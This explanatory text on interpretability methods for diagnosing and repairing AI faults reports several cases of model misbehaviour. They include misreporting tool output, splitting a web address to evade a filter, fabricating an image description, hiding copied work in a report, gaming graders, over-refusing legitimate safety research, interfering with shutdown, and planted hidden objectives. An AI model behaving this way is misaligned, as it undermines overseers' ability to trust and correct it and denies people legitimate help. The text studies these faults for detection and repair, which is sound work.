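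Suppose the activations measure 3 along a latent's direction, 2 above the average of 1, and the gradient along that direction is −0.4 for the bad answer and 0.1 for the good one. The latent contributes 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 to the bad answer and −0.1 × 2 = −0.2 to the good one, a difference of 1.0. A latent that measured 9 but had a gradient of zero for both answers would get a difference of zero, even though ranking by activation could have put it first.

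In one test, Dupre la Tour and Mossing used 35 pairs of good and bad answers to study a model that had learned to give inaccurate health information. In the other, they used 148 pairs to study a model that sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it shouldn't have. In both tests, the top 100 latents by attribution included more that could steer the behaviour than the top 100 by activation, and their average effect was larger.

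The same latent ranked first in both tests. It is most active on heated political writing, and strengthening it raised misaligned answers by 53 percentage points and unwanted endorsement by 40. Nobody had expected the two faults to share a cause, and a developer who investigated them separately by reading outputs would probably not have guessed it. The latent's meaning is less clear. Dupre la Tour and Mossing call it "provocative", which describes the text it produces quite well but doesn't explain why an inflammatory tone should lead a model to agree with a user's mistaken beliefs.

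The comparison covers two ways of choosing latents but no methods that work without an autoencoder, such as steering with the difference between the average activations for bad and good answers.

### What Anthropic found in Claude Opus 4.6

In much of OpenAI's published work, the researchers caused the fault on purpose. Anthropic's cases come from models it was preparing to release, and it reports them in system cards, long documents on each model's abilities and safety tests. Anthropic used sparse autoencoders, attribution graphs and an activation oracle to investigate specific behaviours of Claude Opus 4.6 (*System Card*, February 2026). This oracle wrote a free-form description of each set of activations, whereas those of Karvonen and colleagues answered questions.

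One of the behaviours was the misreported calculation from the previous section, in which the model said a tool had returned 491 when it had returned 492. The first analysis found active latents related to deception, so the developers wondered whether the model was lying. The attribution graph suggested instead that it had reused its own earlier answer. But deception latents became active after the model had written 491, and the oracle described the same point as the start of a deceptive response. Anthropic concludes that the false report began as a mistake, which the model then registered as misleading.

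In a much simpler test, the developers also had the model write the user's next message. It produced replies such as "hold on, are you sure the output is 491?" These replies support the conclusion that the model registered the report as false. The test requires no access to activations, but it could not have shown where the 491 came from.

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in other languages. One user wrote in English about sitting up at 3 a.m. with a glass of vodka while their mother slept in the next room, and the model replied in Russian. The oracle mentioned Russian at the word "next", near the start of the message, and a latent for Russia became active at the same word. The developers examined five conversations, each with a different language, and in all of them the oracle mentioned the eventual language long before the model used it. The model had apparently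 inferred the user's native language from indirect clues. These early mentions rule out a random slip at the start of the reply, but they don't explain why the model replied in the language it had inferred. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* reports that written descriptions of the activations helped researchers find the training data that had caused the switching.

During training, the model sometimes alternated between two answers. On one geometry problem it repeatedly calculated an area of 24 but wrote 48, noted in capital letters that it kept doing so, and finally submitted 48. The training data wrongly listed 48 as the answer, so the model had received a higher reward for it. An attribution graph traced the final answer to a latent that promotes "48" and was active while the model was still reading the problem, and the oracle described 48 as the standard answer. This is convincing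 evidence that the model had memorised the wrong answer. But a developer who saw the transcript would probably have checked the answer key first, which would have been enough to find the error.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests new models, noticed that earlier Claude models often refused to help with legitimate research on AI safety. Anthropic reproduced the refusals and tried to reduce them. Opus 4.6 refused 14% of the requests in Anthropic's own set, down from around 60% for the Claude 4.5 models, and 26% of the Institute's tasks, down from 60% for Opus 4.5.

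To find out why some refusals remained, the developers examined a request for a program that would make test prompts look like ordinary use. The model refused, claiming that this would undermine safety testing. More realistic tests are better tests, so the developers suspected that the model was concealing its real reason. But latents for harmful and deceptive requests were already active while the model read the request, starting around the phrase about a model not being able to tell that it is being evaluated. The developers found no further signs of concealment where the model gave its reason. It seems to have misread the request as harmful. The developers had reached a similar view by rewording requests, because refusals were often easy to avoid and seemed to depend on wording common in attempts at misuse, such as a long justification.

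Another fault disappeared from the outputs but not from the activations. An early version sometimes referred to instructions from Jones Foods, a fictional company from a published experiment on AI deception, although the prompt didn't mention it. Anthropic didn't specifically address this, but the final version no longer mentioned the company on the prompt that the developers retested. When the oracle read the final version's activations on that prompt, it still mentioned Jones Foods, and often December 2024, when the experiment was published. Checking only the outputs would have missed this remaining association.

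Anthropic chose which cases to publish, so the cases don't show how often the tools failed to help. In most of them, the tools explained a symptom that someone had already seen. Monitoring latents related to being tested is closer to a method of discovery. Anthropic did this during training and found the latents active for a good reason in about one in 1,000 transcripts. Some of those transcripts came from broken tasks, such as one with an empty database and one that asked for a proof of a false theorem. However, the model had usually written down its suspicion, so a text search might have found many of these transcripts.

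### Monitoring a whole training run

By June 2026 Anthropic was monitoring on a much larger scale. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 describes probes for dishonesty, cheating, emotions and awareness of being tested. The probes ran on every transcript for most of post-training, the stage in which a model learns to behave as an assistant. Another Claude model sorted the highest-scoring transcripts, and people reviewed the most worrying ones. A Claude-based investigator then looked for activations that seemed inconsistent with the model's stated reasoning, mainly using a natural language autoencoder of the kind Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed.

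The developers sometimes corrected training problems they found through this monitoring, but they never used a probe's score as a training reward. That is a sensible precaution, because a model rewarded for low scores might learn to evade the probe instead of stopping the behaviour.

In one test, the model's instructions forbade direct internet access, and a filter blocked its first attempt to open a web page. The model wrote that it would just check whether the network was reachable, and then split the address into pieces so that the filter wouldn't recognise it. The description of its activations called this a trick to bypass the filter. In another test, the developers replaced an image with a placeholder. The model still described the image in detail, while the descriptions of its activations repeatedly mentioned fabrication.

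A careful reader would have caught the misbehaviour in both tests without looking inside the model. The split address is visible in the command, and the developers knew there was no image. The descriptions add evidence that the model was not simply confused. This affects the choice of fix, because clearer instructions might help a confused model but are less likely to help one that has registered the rule and is avoiding it. Similarly, when an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, cheated on a training task, Anthropic found signs in its activations that it was considering how to avoid detection.

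A third example would have been harder to diagnose from the text. A user asked for an exhaustive search of a collection of papers, and the model made a single search and stopped. The descriptions mentioned a token budget that was about to run out, although the model had 2.43 million tokens left. If the description is right, a developer should look for whatever taught the model to act as if its budget were low, instead of just telling it to be thorough. But Anthropic warns that these descriptions can be invented and that they show only an association on their own. A developer could test this one by stating the remaining budget more prominently and seeing whether the model searches for longer.

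Probes sometimes detected things they weren't built to detect. The "feeling bored" probe flagged a programming task in which the model had found the finished solution in the project's history, copied from it, and not mentioned this in its final report. A text search would have needed the right keyword to find this case. The probe's accidental find was useful, but developers can't plan on such accidents.

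### When the measurements disagree

Anthropic's most thorough investigation was of grader awareness, its term for internal signs that the model expects something to score its work. Anthropic studied this in programming tasks from training, using a somewhat different version of Mythos 5. It took 50 random tokens from each transcript, generated descriptions of the activations, and had a Claude model judge whether the descriptions showed awareness of a grader. Mostly the descriptions showed only an expectation of being graded, but in some tasks they suggested the model was choosing its actions to please the grader.

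They also compared the activations with what they call contrastive vectors. To make one, they subtract the activations for one prompt from those for a similar prompt that mentions the concept:

$$v = h(\text{"writing code and will be graded"}) - h(\text{"writing code"})$$

This requires only two runs of the model and no autoencoder. The vectors agreed fairly well with the written descriptions. A program that searched the model's written reasoning for references to nonexistent guidelines flagged far fewer transcripts. Sparse autoencoders failed altogether, which Anthropic attributes to either the lack of a latent for such a complicated concept or labels that didn't reveal it.

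To test whether grader awareness affected behaviour, the developers steered the model against it. In its messages to users, the model was then less likely to flag minor decisions as judgement calls, advertise its own good conduct, or announce that it was following instructions. Its reward also fell. The developers also rewrote training prompts to look more like real use, which reduced the same habits but lowered measured awareness only modestly. So grader awareness was probably one of several causes. Anthropic describes the effects as mainly superficial and reports making no changes to the training process in direct response to concerns about grader awareness.

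In this case, examining the model's internals revealed something that reading its reasoning mostly missed. The contrastive vectors were among the simplest tools available, but the developers might not have thought to build them if graders hadn't appeared in the written descriptions.

Measurements of how strongly the model suspected it was being tested agreed less well. Anthropic estimated this with written descriptions, contrastive vectors and a follow-up question asking the model how likely it was that the conversation was a test. All three gave higher values for artificial tests than for real use, and for suspicious scenarios than for innocuous ones, but the correlations between them were small. For tests based on real programming sessions, the vectors gave scores close to those for real use, while the descriptions and the follow-up question gave clearly higher ones. Either there are several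 kinds of suspicion or some of the measurements are poor, and a developer who used only one method wouldn't see the disagreement.

Steering results also vary. In Anthropic's tests of Opus 4.6, weakening a vector for "being tested" rather than "having a conversation" moderately increased misbehaviour. In the Mythos 5 tests, at a tenth of the strength, the same vector had no more effect than irrelevant vectors, such as one for a train arriving rather than leaving. Another vector, for behaving differently when observed, did increase misbehaviour, but some irrelevant vectors had effects of similar size. Without irrelevant vectors for comparison, a developer could easily mistake a general disturbance of the model for the effect of one concept. The "being tested" vector may also partly control how friendly and conversational the model is, according to work by Aranguri and Bloom that Anthropic cites.

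### Looking for faults that someone has planted

In a real case, nobody knows the correct diagnosis for certain, so researchers have planted hidden behaviours in models and asked others to find them. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue high scores from reward models, the systems that grade answers during training. They first gave it invented documents about habits that reward models supposedly score highly, such as adding chocolate to recipes. They then trained it to exploit some of these habits, and it also exploited others that had appeared only in the documents.

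Four teams who knew nothing about this objective investigated the model. Three had access to its parameters and training data, and all found the objective, using sparse autoencoders, unusual prompts and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only question the model and did not find the objective.

The result suggests that access helps, but it doesn't show which kind, because the fourth team had neither the parameters nor the data. The data contained the documents that described the habits, so a team could find the answer by searching for the right phrase, without examining any activations. With only four teams, skill and luck could also have affected the result.

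*AuditBench* (2026) is a larger test, with 56 models and 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as excessive deference to users or opposition to AI regulation. The researchers trained the models not to admit to these behaviours when asked. In place of human teams, a language model investigated them with different sets of tools. It did best with tools that only question the model, using many varied prompts written by a second language model. Tools that examine activations helped in some cases but less overall. Behaviours were easier to find when the researchers had planted them by training on invented documents rather than example conversations.

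Part of the explanation is that the investigator often didn't use its tools well. A tool could produce helpful evidence and still not lead the investigator to the right answer, so a person might get more out of the same activations. The test also favours questioning to some extent, because the right prompt can bring out each planted behaviour. A fault that appears once in 100,000 conversations would be much harder to find that way. Still, questioning a model takes few resources, and these results are a good reason to do a lot of it before training an autoencoder.

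### Sparse autoencoders against simpler methods

Other researchers have compared sparse autoencoders with simpler tools on tasks that have known answers. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues trained probes on 113 datasets, using either latents or ordinary activations. They chose conditions in which latents ought to help, such as very few examples or many wrong labels. Latents sometimes did better on individual datasets but had no consistent advantage.

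*AxBench* (2025) tested methods for steering models and detecting concepts in text. For steering, telling the model what to do in the prompt worked best. For detection, using the difference between average activations with and without the concept worked very well. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive at either task.

These results make sense when a developer can already name the concept. If you have 500 harmful requests and 500 harmless ones, a probe can use everything in the activations that separates the two groups. A sparse autoencoder learned its list of features without those examples, and it discards some information when it reconstructs the activations, so a probe that uses those features is at a disadvantage.

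In 2026 Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues raised a more basic objection in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They fixed some parts of an autoencoder at random values and trained only the rest, much as Adebayo and colleagues had tested saliency maps by randomising a network's weights. The partly random versions came close to fully trained ones:

| Measure | Partly random | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
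| How well labels fit the latents | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Probing with a few latents | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing a model's answer through latents | 0.73 | 0.72 |

They also made artificial data from a known list of concepts. The autoencoders explained 71% of the variance in these data but recovered only 9% of the concepts.

The table shows that these scores are poor evidence that an autoencoder has found the concepts a model uses, but trained latents may still be useful. The parts that were not random could still adapt to the data, and the toxic persona latent passed a stricter test than any in the table. It changed a model's behaviour in both directions, and its activation separated every misaligned model from every aligned one in that study.

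The usual reply, made by Peng, Movva and colleagues in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (2025), is that sparse autoencoders are for finding concepts nobody has thought of. A developer who doesn't suspect hospital tags won't train a probe for them, but a list of latents might include one for them. The "provocative" latent behind two apparently unrelated faults supports this reply, because nobody would have trained a probe for it. Anthropic's failure to find grader awareness with its autoencoders counts against the reply, because grader awareness was the kind of unexpected concept they are supposed to reveal.

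A developer can combine the two approaches by looking through an autoencoder's latents for a concept to test, then building a probe or a set of test prompts for it. The developer only has to find the right concept once, so it matters much less that the latents are incomplete.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team was less positive about sparse autoencoders, and in March 2025 it announced that it would give them a lower priority. It reported that probes on ordinary activations had detected harmful requests better than probes on sparse autoencoder latents, particularly for kinds of request that were not in the training data. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published that December, Neel Nanda and colleagues recommend that researchers across the field start from a concrete problem, try the simplest method first, and judge any method by whether it helps with a task whose result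 they can measure. By this standard, a method that reconstructs activations well but doesn't help anyone detect or fix a fault has not yet proved useful.

In an experiment by Palisade Research, some models interfered with a script that was going to shut them down before they finished their tasks, which many people took as a sign of self-preservation. In July 2025, Rajamanoharan and Nanda investigated this behavior in Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They read the model's reasoning, without needing to examine its activations, and found that it was treating the shutdown as an obstacle to the work it had been told to complete. When they changed the instructions to make clear that allowing the shutdown took priority, the model stopped interfering.

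This worked because the model's reasoning contained the explanation, which could be tested by changing the prompt. Developers should try this approach first. It would have worked less well for the grader awareness in Mythos 5, where searching the written reasoning flagged only a small part of what the activations suggested.

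## How do developers trace a fault to the training data and repair it?

Rewording the instructions stopped Gemini from interfering with its shutdown, but fixing a fault that comes from training usually requires changing the data or the parameters. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* describes a hypothetical tool, similar to a software debugger, that would trace bad behaviour to parts of the model and sets of training data and help developers correct it with precise edits. Parts of such a tool already exist, but finding a fault helps less with repairing it than the comparison with a debugger suggests.

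### Weighting one training example differently

OpenAI could trace its goblins by searching for a word. For a fault without a keyword, a developer can ask how an output would change if one training example had counted for slightly more or less. Retraining without each example in turn would answer this, but 100,000 examples would require 100,000 training runs. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, estimated the answer from a single trained model, using a technique from statistics:

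$$I(z, z_{\text{test}}) = -\nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{test}})^\top\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z)$$

Here $z$ is a training example, $z_{\text{test}}$ is the case the developer wants to explain, and $H$, the Hessian, contains the second derivatives of the average training loss. The gradient for $z$ measures how the loss on that example changes with the parameters. The inverse Hessian converts this gradient into the parameter shift caused by giving $z$ more weight, which is small if it would sharply raise the loss on the other examples. The test gradient then converts the shift into a change in the loss on the test case. Removing one of $n$ examples lowers its weight by $1/n$, so the predicted change in the test loss is $-I/n$.

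Suppose a model has a single parameter, the number of days it expects every patient to stay in hospital. With a squared-error loss, training on 100 patients sets this parameter to their average stay, 5 days. But a clerk has typed one stay of 5.5 days as 55. For a new patient who stayed 4 days, the loss is 1 and its gradient is 2. The mistyped record has a gradient of 2 × (5 − 55) = −100, and $H$ is 2, so the influence is −2 × ½ × (−100) = 100. Removing the record should therefore lower the loss by 100/100 = 1, to zero. If the developer removes it and retrains, the average drops to about 4.49 and the loss to 0.24. The loss falls by less than estimated because the formula assumes a tiny change in the record's weight.

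In this formula, a positive value means the training example increases the loss on the test case. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) uses the opposite sign, so a positive score marks an example that supports the prediction. Developers should check which convention their software follows before deleting any examples.

The main obstacle is the size of the Hessian. The pneumonia network has nearly seven million parameters, so its Hessian would have about 48 trillion entries and be far too large to invert. Koh and Liang multiply the Hessian by a vector without building the matrix itself, which takes about as long as computing a gradient. A series of these multiplications approximates $H^{-1}$ times the test gradient, and they can reuse that result for every training example.

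Some faster methods leave out the Hessian and score examples by how similar their gradients are to the test gradient, as *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution* (2026) describes. This can lose important information. When Koh and Liang left out the Hessian for a model that distinguishes handwritten 1s from 7s, every 7 in the training data seemed to help it recognise another 7, although some did harm.

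### Wrong labels and missing patients

Influence scores can reveal wrong labels, which heat maps failed to do in the planted-fault experiments described earlier. Koh and Liang flipped 10% of the labels on 4,147 emails and trained a spam filter on them. They ranked the emails by each one's influence on its own loss, which estimates how much worse the filter would do on that email if it had not trained on it. A mislabelled email tends to rank high because the other emails don't support its label. In a simulated review, checking emails in this order repaired the data with fewer checks than starting with the highest losses or going in random order. The filter was a linear model, the type for which influence estimates are most reliable.

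In their other test, which is closer to debugging, the researchers trained a model on about 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would return to hospital. Only 24 of the patients were children under ten, and three of those had returned. The researchers removed 20 of the children who had not returned, and the model then misclassified many children in the test set. The model's weights did little to explain these errors, since 14 of the 127 variables had a larger weight than the one for being a child. But for one misclassified child, the four children left in the training data were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient.

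Those four records were correct, and deleting them would have left no children in the training data. Repairing the model required the 20 missing children, but an influence score can't identify an example that isn't in the data. The researchers also picked a misclassified child to explain, so they already knew where the errors were. Adebayo and colleagues advise developers using heat maps to choose an image that contains the suspected signal. The same advice applies to these rankings, so they offer little help to a developer who doesn't already suspect a particular fault.

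### Checking the estimates by retraining

Koh and Liang compared their estimates with the results of actual retraining. On a small network with 2,616 parameters, the predicted and actual changes in loss had a correlation of 0.86 for the 100 most influential training examples.

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, used a faster approximation of the inverse Hessian to apply influence functions to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. One of their test cases was a reply in which an assistant refuses to let people shut it down. In a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential training passages only shared words with the reply, such as "continue" and "existing", while in the largest model they shared its theme. The largest model's top passage came from a story in which a computer called Hal pleads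 with its crew to stay.

The influence was spread over many passages, so deleting the most influential few would probably not have changed the behaviour much. Grosse and colleagues searched only a fraction of the training text and left out fine-tuning. The most important limitation they acknowledge is that influence functions poorly match the real effect of retraining a neural network.

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, greatly improved the accuracy. They fix the order of the examples and every other source of chance, so that the same data always produces the same model. They then differentiate the test loss backwards through every step of training, with respect to the weight $w_i$ of each example. The predicted loss after removing a set of examples $S$ is

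$$f(\text{without } S) \approx f(\text{all}) - \sum_{i \in S} \frac{\partial f}{\partial w_i}.$$

To test the predictions, the researchers removed random 1% subsets of the training data, retrained the models, and compared the predicted losses with the actual ones. The rank correlation was 0.96 for an image classifier, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. For a language model with two billion parameters, it was 0.97, while the earlier methods did no better than guessing.

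These results are excellent, but they are for random subsets. A developer would remove examples that all push the model in the same direction, and the formula is still a straight-line estimate. In the hospital-stay example, the exact derivative gives the same overestimate as before. The method also requires a training procedure that responds smoothly to small changes in the data, and standard procedures often don't. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) shows how to modify standard procedures so that they do, for models of up to two billion parameters.

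Tracing each prediction requires its own backward pass through training, which takes about as much computation as the training itself, so 50 wrong answers would require 50 passes. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, use fewer passes by measuring combinations of answers and estimating the individual scores from them. They report better results than existing alternatives for the same number of passes, on an image classifier and a language model with 92 million parameters. If all 50 answers have the same fault, one pass on the sum of their losses may be enough, since it shows which training examples contributed to them overall.

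A developer may want to trace a habit instead of particular answers. *Concept Influence* (2026) allows this by replacing the test loss with any differentiable measure of behaviour. In principle, the developer can then ask which documents strengthened something like the toxic persona.

An influential example may not have the property the developer is looking for. For example, a document might score highly for a goblin metaphor because of its playful tone but contain no goblins. *Under the Influence* (2026) points out that earlier studies of language models' pretraining data didn't verify that influential examples had the relevant property. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that using a single type of method may give an incomplete picture. For a small fine-tuning set, retraining without the suspected examples is the most convincing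 check and is often practical.

### Six ways to repair a network

In an additive model, a developer can redraw a bad term, and in a concept bottleneck model, correct a concept score. Ordinary networks have no such readable parts, and the available repairs require different kinds of diagnosis:

| Repair | What the developer needs to know | What it can damage |
|---|---|---|
| Remove or relabel examples and retrain | Which examples cause the fault | Whatever else those examples taught |
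| Add examples that break the correlation | Which signal or group predicts the answer by accident | Accuracy where the pattern still holds |
| Penalise attributions to forbidden inputs | Where the signal is in each input | Use of real evidence in the same place |
| Retrain only the last layer | Which groups to balance | Accuracy on the most common group |
| Steer activations | A direction for the behaviour | Coherence and unrelated behaviour |
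| Edit weights | The wrong output and its replacement | Related facts |

An influence ranking may not predict the effect of removing the highest-ranked examples, which is the obvious repair. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence scores corresponded only weakly to the effects of such changes in language models. It compares deleting the most influential examples with giving them more weight and with rewriting their responses. Rewriting has the advantage that the model still trains on the same questions.

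Developers may need to add many examples to remove a misleading correlation from the training data. Suppose 100 X-rays with pneumonia all have a metal token and 100 healthy ones don't. If the developer adds 10 healthy X-rays with the token and 10 pneumonia X-rays without it, 100 of the 110 X-rays with the token still show pneumonia, so the token predicts the disease 91% of the time. The token stops being useful for prediction only after the developer adds 100 X-rays of each kind. Even then, the network could recognise the hospital from other parts of the image.

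Balancing the disease rates between hospitals deals with all these clues at once, including ones nobody has identified. With equal rates, Zech and colleagues' network did better in Indiana but worse on held-out X-rays, a loss a developer has to accept to remove the shortcut. The developer needed to know only that the hospital mattered, which is far less than a heat map is meant to show.

If the location of the signal is known, the developer can forbid the network to use it. In *Right for the Right Reasons* (2017), Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez add a penalty on the gradient at forbidden inputs:

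$$L = L_{\text{answer}} + \lambda \sum_j m_j \left(\frac{\partial}{\partial x_j} \sum_k \log p_k\right)^2$$

The mask $m_j$ is 1 for forbidden pixels and 0 for the rest, and $p_k$ is the predicted probability of class $k$. A mask works for a token in a corner, but it can't separate a blur or a difference in contrast from the image itself. The penalty also depends on the gradient, which is zero where the output is flat, so the penalty may be zero even if the network's output differs between a dark corner and a bright one.

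Retraining only the last layer is much faster. The developer leaves the rest of the network unchanged and fits new weights for the final sum, using a small balanced dataset. If 1,000 activations feed a single output, the developer trains only 1,001 parameters. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson found in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) that this could match or outperform more elaborate methods on standard tests. The method works only if the earlier layers already detect the real evidence. Those layers still detect the spurious signal, so later fine-tuning could bring the fault back.

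Steering doesn't change the model's parameters, so the developer can switch it off if it causes trouble. But the system has to apply it whenever the model runs, and strong steering made some of GPT-4o's answers incoherent. Training on a small amount of good data can be enough for a lasting repair, as it was for the version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on insecure code.

### Where a fact is stored and where an edit works

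Weight editing appeals to developers who want to correct one fact without retraining. A well-known method, ROME, changes a single matrix $W$ in one layer of neurons. Suppose the neurons' activations for "Paris" are $k$, so the layer outputs $Wk$, and the developer wants it to output $v^*$ instead. In simplified form, the edit is

$$W' = W + \frac{(v^* - Wk)\,k^\top}{k^\top k}.$$

Multiplying $W'$ by $k$ gives exactly $v^*$. But the edit also changes the output for another city with activations $k'$, by $(k \cdot k')/(k \cdot k)$ times the change for Paris. If that ratio is 0.3 for Marseille, 30% of the change intended for Paris also applies to Marseille. The full method uses statistics about many other subjects to reduce these unintended changes.

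ROME's designers used causal tracing, a form of activation patching, to choose which layer to edit. Causal tracing adds noise to the subject of a sentence, restores the original activations at a few layers, and measures how much of the right answer's probability returns. For "The Space Needle is in the city of", one model gave "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 without the noise and 0.001 with it. If restoring some layers raised the probability to 0.5, those layers would have a tracing effect of about 54%.

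Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, found that locating a fact by tracing did little to predict where an edit would succeed. They replaced each of 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, with a false one and measured the rise in the false answer's probability as a share of the largest possible rise. Edits at layer 6 averaged 99%, although tracing placed many of the facts in other layers. These edits worked slightly worse for the facts that tracing placed at layer 6 (the correlation was −0.13). Across all the layers they tried, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

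ROME scored above 96% at every layer except the last, so tracing had little variation to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Across all of these, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing still added at most about three percentage points. The experiments covered simple English facts in two fairly old models, and the results may not carry over to larger models or to other ways of locating a behaviour.

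Hase and colleagues suggest that information builds up from layer to layer, so an edit in one place can override what other layers contribute. If so, the old fact may still be in the model, which is a good reason to test the edit with differently worded questions.

This makes explanations less useful for choosing repairs than developers might hope. Tracing shows where the model carries a fact, but developers may have to try edits in several places to find where a change works best. Developers also commonly confirm a diagnosis by checking that an edit succeeds at the layer the explanation picked out. If an edit works at nearly any layer, that success is hardly evidence that the explanation was right. The developer would have to show that the same edit works less well elsewhere.

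### Training a model on its own probe scores

If a probe can detect a fault, developers might train the model to lower the probe's score. But this training could lower the score without removing the fault. Suppose a probe reads one activation, which is 3 when the model invents a fact, and flags any value above 1. Training could shrink this activation to 0.5 and make the later weights on it six times as large. The rest of the network would then receive the same signal as before, but the probe would no longer flag it.

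Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) at Goodfire tried to avoid this in *Features as Rewards*. They used probes to reduce false claims by Gemma 3, a language model with 12 billion parameters. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with access to web search, labelled claims in Gemma's long answers as supported or not, and the researchers trained probes to reproduce these labels. When a probe flagged a claim, Gemma had to keep, retract or correct it. Other probes then scored the retraction or correction, and reinforcement learning rewarded Gemma for high scores.

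As a safeguard, the probes that gave the rewards read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it processed the new text, so the trained model couldn't raise its score by changing its own activations. It could still have learned to write text that produced misleading activations in the frozen copy.

The complete system made 58% fewer false claims than the original model, but most of this came from running the probes alongside it:

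| Source of the improvement | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The trained model makes fewer false claims by itself | 10 |
| Later text improves because earlier corrections are in view | 35 |
| Corrections resolve the flagged claims | 13 |

For a developer who wants to repair the model itself, the relevant figure is 10%. The monitoring also caught only 56% of the false claims, and the model handled 42% of those badly. The strongest argument for the method is its low cost, since computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 using Gemini.

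The researchers checked whether the model had merely learned to score well on the probes without improving its answers. It made almost as many claims per answer as before (63.4 compared with 63.6), so it hadn't started avoiding claims. In a blind comparison, Gemini chose its answers 50.9% of the time. Most benchmark scores barely changed, though one test of general knowledge fell from 69.2 to 67.2. Because Gemini graded the final results instead of the probes, exploiting the probes is an unlikely explanation for those results. But the researchers had trained the probes on Gemini's labels, so any systematic error in its grading could have affected both the training and the test. They checked labels by hand to limit this risk.

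So the 2026 evidence in favour is one careful experiment with a modest effect on the model itself. Against it, Prasad and colleagues cite work by Bailey and colleagues (2024) on activations that evade this kind of monitoring, and concede that more training might defeat their own safeguard. Anthropic's refusal to use probe scores as rewards for Mythos 5 is a precaution, not an experimental result, but it keeps the probes as independent evidence of whether a fault is gone. A probe loses that independence once it is used as a reward, as does a heat map once training penalises attributions, so developers who train on one measure need to keep another that the training never used.

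### Checking a repair

Any of these repairs can appear to work for the wrong reason. Koh and Liang's model for hospital patients is a convenient example of how to check for this, because the cause of its fault is known.

The developer first reproduces the fault on a set of cases, not just the one that attracted attention. In this example, they measure the error rate for children and compare it with the rate for adults. If the fault appears only sometimes, as in a language model that words each reply differently, they run each case several times.

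Before changing anything, the developer writes down what the change should do. If the errors on children occur because children are missing from the training data, restoring them should sharply reduce those errors and barely affect the errors on adults. Otherwise, the errors on children should stay about the same. The prediction is useful even if it fails, because an equal drop in errors for both groups means that something other than the suspected cause has changed.

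Then the developer makes that one change and retrains the model. The error rate can fall by chance, because two training runs on identical data produce different models. To measure this variation, the developer also retrains on the unrepaired data with new random starting values. For an edit or a steering vector, the equivalent control is a random change of the same size.

The developer needs to test the repair on new cases, having chosen it by studying the old ones. For a language model, these should include reworded questions and closely related facts. The test also needs enough cases to reveal a rare fault. If the fault still occurs in 1% of cases, it takes about 300 to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

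Developers need to test separately for side effects, because a repair may have moved the fault elsewhere, as when deleting the asthma variable shifts its effect to wheezing. Prasad and colleagues' checks are a good example to follow, particularly the count of claims, since a model can easily avoid errors by saying less. Developers can also keep the original failing cases and rerun them after every later round of training, because further training may bring the fault back.
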